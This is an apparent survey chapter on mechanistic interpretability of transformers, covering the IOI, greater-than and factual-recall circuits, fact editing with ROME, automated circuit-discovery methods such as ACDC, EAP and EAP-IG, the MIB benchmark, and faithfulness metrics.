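Wang and colleagues explained the IOI task with a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the remaining name. The table shows where each class of head acts in "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to". Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

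| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "sat" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "sat" | Same as the duplicate-token heads |
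| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

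Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backward from the logits, and first found the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and negative name movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10). Replacing a name mover's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names greatly reduced the logit difference, while doing the same to a negative name mover increased it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first three heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name and passed it through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding, as if the head were attending only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads did the same with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the loss when the model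 is wrong.

They next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little information about the task, and so they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at "to". They found the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). When they patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

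An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from the name "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both signals pointed to the wrong name.

| Signal reversed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.55 |
| Name | 1.77 |
| Position | −0.99 |
| Both | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more. Reversing it was enough to make the model favour "John".

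The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they get this position from other heads. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. They then traced the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads. They also found three heads with less clear attention patterns that affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. These three complete the duplicate-token and induction classes in the table.

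On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave like standard induction heads, which would copy "sat" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, however, they mainly supply the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that changing the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So a label based on a head's behaviour on one kind of text may not describe its role in a particular circuit.

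The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right answer should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the other name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

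The task also needs MLP layers, though none appear among the 26 components. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in their main experiments. When they ablated the first one, the model favoured the wrong name. Ablating any other MLP layer alone had little effect, but ablating all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how names and positions move through the model, but leaves out some of the processing the task requires.

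### Greater-than

MLP layers perform the main computation in the greater-than task. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The total probability of all later years minus that of all other years averaged 81.7%, so the model usually does this well.

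For the corrupted prompt, they changed the starting year to 1701. A component that normally boosts years after 32 then boosts years after 01, including wrong answers such as 15. They patched each component's direct path to the logits and found that MLP layers 8 to 11 (again counting from zero) had the largest effects, along with one attention head (head 1 in layer 9).

These MLP layers act at the last token, so some head must bring the starting year to them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien patched the paths into the MLP layers and found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8. All the heads in the circuit attend to the two digits of the starting year. When the researchers projected the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring token was the starting year. The heads therefore copy "32" to the last position but don't work out which years are later.

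MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of exactly the years after the starting year. Layer 11 raises roughly the next 50 years, which may reflect how long such events usually last. Layer 8 shows no such pattern and acts mostly through the later layers. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other MLP layers reduced it by 39%. For layer 10, the reductions were 56% and 16%, respectively.

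No single neuron can compute greater-than, because the cutoff has to move with the starting year. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it always raises and lowers the logits of the same years, and only the strength of the effect changes. In layer 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect when patched. The ten most important neurons each boosted a different pattern of years, and their summed outputs approximated the greater-than function.

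Hanna, Liu and Variengien could not fully explain how the MLP layers choose these activations. In the vectors that the heads supply, years lie in numerical order along a curve, which looks useful for comparing numbers, but removing the dimensions that contain this curve hardly changed performance. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

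They also tested whether this was a general circuit for comparing numbers. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 88.9% of its performance on sentences about price ranges, such as "ranges from $1732 to $17". On a list of increasing years it kept only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when they added one MLP layer and two heads to the circuit. The model also used the circuit when greater-than was the wrong comparison. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicted years after 32. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where greater-than would have been right, it used different heads and MLP layers and repeated 32.

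The model used different components again for lists that suggest an exact answer, such as "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", so the greater-than circuit is not a general arithmetic circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien suggest that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLP layers might, for example, contain a memorised list of the years that follow each starting year.

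### Factual recall

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to supply information that isn't in the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of this information in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle".

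Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL, then restored some of the model's original activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt.

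Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts. On prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer "Apple"), they prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%. The effect of blocking the subject peaked in later layers than the effect of blocking the other words, so the models first bring the relation ("is owned by") to the last position and only then use the subject.

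By that point, the vector at the subject's last token contains a lot of information. Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens on average also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero, but by less than 30% when they did the same to attention layers. Projection is only an approximate way of reading a vector, particularly in early layers, but causal tracing also suggests that MLP layers supply most of the information about the subject.

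It is mostly attention that selects the right fact. In GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads did more than pass on the most prominent item in the subject's own vector, since the right answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average.

Attention heads may store some of the knowledge themselves. For cases in which an attention layer had produced the answer, Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's OV matrix by the token embeddings to see which tokens it maps to which. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights alone connected a token of the subject to the answer. These connections were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and some heads contained hundreds of them. A head that maps "Beats Music" to "Apple"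 transforms information as well as moving it.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns an output when given a pattern of neuron activations. Let k be the pattern at the last token of the subject, and let v be an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME replaces W with

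W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Meng and colleagues estimate the matrix C from Wikipedia text. It describes which neurons tend to be active together, and it keeps the edit from changing the layer's other outputs more than necessary. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now returns the new output for this subject. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

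This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the MLP layers store the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. But at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

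They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually target, but edits within that range still worked.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer is a special case because no later head can carry a change at the subject's position to the end of the prompt, and this probably accounts for much of the effect of layer choice. However, ROME's high success rate can't fully explain the lack of connection between tracing results and editing success, because Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection with other editing methods,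 measures of success, models and datasets.

A second reply is that tracing and editing measure different things, since tracing restores a true fact after the subject has been obscured, while editing installs a false one in a normal run. Hase and colleagues designed a version of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

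The original hypothesis also allows for some mismatch, because Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. An edit might therefore work at several of these layers even if the model had stored the fact at only one. The conjecture doesn't explain why edits also worked in the first layer and near the end of the network. Geva and colleagues, who cite the mismatch as a motivation for their study, describe a process that could explain it better. If later heads read the answer from the subject's position, an edit at almost any earlier layer can succeed by writing a strong enough signal to that position, wherever the original fact came from.

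Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study where a model represents facts. Their result mainly undermines inferring where a fact is stored from where it can be edited. A successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, which is weak evidence that the layer stored it. Zhang and Nanda found that the tracing results are also less clear-cut without noise.

### Do heads only move information?

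Greater-than fits the rule of thumb best, because the heads bring the starting year to the last position and the MLP layers compare it with other years. The rule works less well for the other tasks. IOI also requires a comparison, to detect that "John" appears twice, but heads do this by matching queries with keys. Induction heads do the same to find an earlier copy of the current token. Heads can therefore compute whether two things match, and the result determines what they move.

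Whether factual recall relies more on attention or MLP layers may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in recall in GPT-type models. In Qwen-based models, however, its interventions located factual associations more in attention than in MLP layers. The account from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J therefore does not describe factual recall in all transformers.

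MLP layers can also take part in a circuit that could work without them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains. The model could either estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself or identify which chain produced it and use what it had memorised about that chain.

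When the set was large, the model learned to estimate the probabilities with an induction circuit. The second attention layer found earlier occurrences of the current state and identified which states had followed them. Elhage and colleagues had found such circuits in models without MLP layers, but in this model the queries, keys and values depended mainly on the output of the first MLP layer.

When the set of chains was small, the model memorised them. Its best memorising circuit needed both attention layers and both MLP layers. Together they built up a representation of which chain the sequence came from, and later layers used it to adjust their predictions. This work alternated between heads and MLP layers, so no single component identified the chain or retrieved its probabilities. In the strategy the model learned first, by contrast, the roles were separate. The first attention layer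 averaged over the sequence to find how common each state was, and an MLP layer turned the result into a prediction.

### Small and large models

The four accounts rest on models of very different sizes, and the evidence for the larger ones is usually less detailed.

| Task | Models with evidence from interventions | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Small models in detail; up to 3 billion parameters on a synthetic task | Examples and correlations up to 13 billion parameters |
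| IOI | GPT-2 small | A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | None from a larger model in the original study |
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | A different balance in Qwen-based models |

Induction heads have the best evidence of being general, since Olsson and colleagues found them in every model with more than one layer that they examined. But researchers could derive the whole mechanism from the weights only in small models without MLP layers. The IOI circuit may not carry over even to GPT-2 medium, the next larger version of GPT-2. Wang and colleagues found that that model also has a small set of heads that directly affect the names' logits, but some of them attend to neither name.

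## How are circuits found automatically?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by running path-patching experiments one at a time, using each result to choose the next. This takes a long time and depends on the researchers' judgement about which connections to follow. Testing every connection, or edge, is also slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each test needs its own run of the model on every pair of prompts, so 100 pairs would require more than three million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more computation. Testing edges separately can also miss those that matter only in combination, and there are far too many combinations to try.

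Conmy and colleagues divide a circuit study into three steps: choosing a behaviour, prompts and a performance measure; choosing how fine-grained the graph should be; and patching repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The algorithms in this section automate only the third step. A researcher still has to write the prompts and, afterwards, work out what each component in the circuit does.

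### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), works backward through the graph from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Take one edge into the output and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, remove the edge permanently, which means that it carries its corrupted value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
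4. Repeat this for every other edge into the output, then for the edges into each earlier component, until the search reaches the input.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so the order in which it tests edges can change the circuit it finds. If either of two heads is enough on its own, ACDC removes the edge from the one it tests first and then has to keep the edge from the other, so the circuit contains only one of the heads. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

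The choice of ablation mattered more. In tests on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built to run known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced removed edges with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts.

ACDC is also expensive. Khadka ran it on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, and it needed between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes for each. (This is less than one per edge, probably because ACDC can skip a component once nothing in the circuit uses its output.)

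### Scoring every edge at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of a patch without running it. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations estimates how much swapping them would change the loss.

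Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives an edge from component u to component v the score

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. If the loss is the negative logit difference, a positive score means corrupting the edge should lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's.

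EAP can score every edge in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give the outputs of all the components, and the backward pass gives all the gradients. Computing each edge's score then takes only a dot product. Syed and colleagues found that, averaged over their tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC or other earlier methods.

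The simplest way to turn the scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores, but this can leave a head in the circuit with no inputs. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a component already in the circuit. They rank edges by absolute score because a circuit should also contain parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

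### When the gradient is zero

A gradient measures only how the output changes near one point. Suppose the output is min(z, 1), so it equals z up to 1 and then stays at 1. Let z be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting z lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 2 is zero, so EAP gives z a score of zero.

| Method | Calculation | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patch | min(2, 1) − min(0, 1) | 1 |
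| Gradient at the clean input | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted input | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Average gradient along the path | 2 × ½ | 1 |

Using the gradient at the corrupted input doesn't help, because it is too large. Averaging the gradient between 0 and 2 gives the correct effect, since it is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, for an average of ½. The gradient can also be misleading in an attention head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, because small changes to the head's scores then have almost no effect.

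Hanna and colleagues built this average into EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They run the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings, x and x′, and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5, so EAP-IG needs about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate in the example would be 0.8.

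EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the loss. On the clean prompt with nothing patched, the two sets of predictions being compared are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using the blended inputs, where the gradient isn't zero.

The average is exact only if the activation changes at a constant rate as the input moves from one prompt to the other. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that EAP-IG doesn't account for variation in this rate. In the example, suppose z grows slowly at first and then faster, equalling 2α² when the blend contains a share α of the clean prompt. The gradient is then 1 for about 71% of the way, and the estimated effect is 1.41 instead of 1. An alternative version moves each component's activation,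 rather than the input, along a straight line. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed similarly but was slower, because the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model.

One comparison tested EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement, which uses prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". There, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needs, and selected many heads that had no inputs. Removing the disconnected parts left nothing of its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, and it found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.

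However, EAP-IG's total error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and its ranking of the edges was closer to the exact one only among roughly the top 50. On IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) instead proposes a second-order correction to the estimate.

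### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference in activations but replace the gradient. Their coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output's score backward through a network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The rules aim to keep the total constant, so that no score appears or disappears on the way. In practice, relevance patching (RelP) is an ordinary backward pass with four changes:

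- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats each head's attention pattern as a constant.
- It treats the nonlinear function in an MLP layer as multiplication by a constant, the ratio of its output to its input.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations together.

The last rule halves the gradient in the MLP layers of newer models, which multiply two functions of the same input. If both functions return the input unchanged, an input of 3 gives an output of 3 × 3 = 9. The gradient is 6, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 18, twice the output. Halving the gradient gives 9 again. Arora and colleagues show that without this rule, a path's score would double each time the path went through such a layer.

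In the min(z, 1) example, the third rule gives a ratio of ½ at the clean input and an estimated effect of 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 1, the patch would have no effect, but the rule would estimate 0.5.

RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was greatest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

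Holding attention patterns constant prevents any score from passing through a head's queries or keys, a drawback that these averages can hide. Applied strictly, the rule would give a score of zero to the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, although the IOI circuit depends on those edges. EAP-IG can detect such edges, so the two methods may identify different heads for the same task.

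### Training a gate for each edge

A circuit can also be learned by gradient descent. Each edge gets a gate, g, between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and corrupted values:

value on the edge = g z_u + (1 − g) z′_u

The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates. The loss combines the divergence from the full model's predictions with a penalty for open gates, so a gate stays open only if closing it would increase the divergence by more than it reduces the penalty. After training, each gate is rounded to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, to train gates on whole components this way, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) extends the idea to edges.

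Because training adjusts all the gates together, it can identify an edge that matters only when another is present, which scoring each edge separately can't do. This takes a lot of computing power. Edge Pruning used 32 Nvidia H100 processors for CodeLlama-13B, which has about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and EAP is faster on small datasets. In large models, even very sparse circuits could have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret.

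### Distinguishing token positions

In the graphs described so far, a head is a single node, even though it does different things at different tokens. The name movers, for example, matter at the last token of an IOI prompt. Researchers who patch by hand usually keep track of token positions, but EAP sums an edge's scores over all of them.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors caused by adding up an edge's scores across tokens. An edge that scores +10 at one token and −10 at another gets a total of zero. And an edge that scores 1 at each of 20 tokens ranks above an edge that scores 10 at a single token. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked the edges with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different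 sets of prompts. The second error had an effect of about the same size.

The position-aware version of EAP gives each component a separate node at every position. Most edges connect components at the same position, and the method scores these as ordinary EAP does. For edges between positions, which run through attention heads, it calculates exactly how a head's output would change if one query, key or value came from the corrupted prompt, then multiplies this change by the gradient at the head's output. On the greater-than task, the method reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary EAP, which has to include an edge at every position or at none.

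Combining scores from several prompts is harder when the prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt might both have the label "subject". They add up the scores within each span and average the totals over the prompts. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written labels.

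*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find heads at specific positions without using gradients. The method splits an activation into the part that comes from a chosen source and the rest, then uses algebraic rules to follow both parts through the later layers. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. On three tasks with known circuits, its ranking of heads scored an average of 97%. A score of 100% means that every head in the known circuit ranks above every other head, and 50% is chance.

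### A pruning agent

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour, but Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that can prune a graph for a behaviour it hasn't seen before. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the agent receives the edges' scores and layers and the current circuit's faithfulness. It can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge leading out of one component, or stop. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

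Khadka trained the agent on 12 behaviours, all variants of IOI, greater-than and completing documentation in Python code, and tested it on seven others. Without further training, it found circuits with faithfulness of at least 0.82 on all seven. In another test, on nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept were not in that second circuit, so the agent did more than copy the EAP-IG ranking.

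It still didn't find smaller circuits or use less compute than the older methods. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 for four of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 | More than 3,000 | 290 |

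EAP-IG needs by far the least compute and works well when a few edges account for most of the behaviour, but it can need most of the 3,000 edges when the computation is spread out. ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, it never scored above 0.72. The agent used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but this excludes about 600,000 passes for its original training and about 40,000 for extra training on each new behaviour. The extra training produced the pronoun and syllogism circuits in the table.

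The agent also can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has discarded. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges, half the graph.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Early studies judged these algorithms by how well they recovered circuits that people had found by hand, but those circuits may be incomplete. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, instead measures how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The circuit-finding part uses IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and MIB includes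 only pairs of model and task where the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

Each method has to supply nine circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. MIB runs each circuit with everything outside it corrupted and calculates its faithfulness, which is 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit and 1 if it matches the full model. It then combines the results into two measures:

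- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose that all of a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 because they leave out heads that lower the right answer's score. The method's CPR is then 1.5, which is better than the 1 that a perfect copy of the model would get, but its CMD is 0.5, which is worse than the perfect copy's 0.

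Both measures also give little weight to small circuits, because the area covers sizes from 0% to 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits failed completely below 5% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that would have a CMD of only 0.05. But Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges.

In the first round of results, EAP-IG scored best on most combinations of models and tasks. The choice of ablation could matter more than the choice between EAP and EAP-IG. For IOI in GPT-2 small, both methods had a CMD of 0.03 with activations from a corrupted prompt, but EAP's rose to 0.29 with average activations, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

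BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, then invited researchers to improve on these results, and three teams submitted eight methods. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges from them:

- **Bootstrapping:** They drew ten random samples of the prompts, with repeats allowed, and scored the edges on each. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. They kept only edges whose average score was reliably positive or reliably negative.
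- **A minimum share of positive edges:** They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores before choosing the rest by absolute score.
- **Integer programming:** They replaced the greedy search with a solver that finds the connected circuit of at most k edges with the highest total score.

The gains were modest. Their best combination for each measure beat the greedy search on four of six model-task pairs, and bootstrapping could raise CPR while making CMD much worse. The solver found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves may be the limiting factor. The solver is also slow on large graphs.

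Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined scores from several methods. Their hybrid version averages three kinds of EAP scores with those from Edge Pruning, which starts its training from the EAP-IG scores. The table compares both teams' methods with the earlier ones on MIB's private test set.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
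|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| New edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid of several scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small, but the CMD in Qwen 2.5 was 0.57, which is not much better than random. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. The teams left many combinations untested, mostly on the larger models, and MIB doesn't compare running times.

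Arora and colleagues added RelP in 2026, but only for Llama 3.1, and they call it the best attribution method on the benchmark. It came first or tied for first on three of the five tasks, but its average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's. EAP-IG averaged 0.10, so its advantage over EAP on GPT-2 small doesn't hold for every larger model. Scoring edges instead of whole components made a much larger difference, since the component-level versions of EAP and EAP-IG averaged 0.45 and 0.41.

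## How well does a circuit reproduce the model's behaviour?

Faithfulness is the most common measure of a circuit's quality, and MIB uses it to rank circuit-finding methods. But a faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses or include unnecessary parts, so researchers also assess completeness and minimality.

### Three criteria and their formulas

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the parts in X work normally and everything else is ablated. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ means that everything is ablated. The usual formula is

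faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 2.9, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8.

Some papers leave out the baseline and report F(C) / F(M), which here gives 0.83. The baseline hardly matters for IOI in GPT-2 small, where Hanna and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. But when the task is to name the country of a given capital, the logit differences are 6.12 and −6.72, because the corrupted prompt contains a different capital. A circuit that gave the two countries equal logits would score 0 without the baseline and 0.52 with it.

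Completeness tests the reverse case, in which the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left alone. Arora and colleagues use the formula

completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where M \ C is the model without the circuit. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfect circuit scores 0. If the model in the example still scored 2.0 without the circuit, the result would be 0.5, so half of the behaviour would survive.

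Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter version. For every set K of parts in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way:

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

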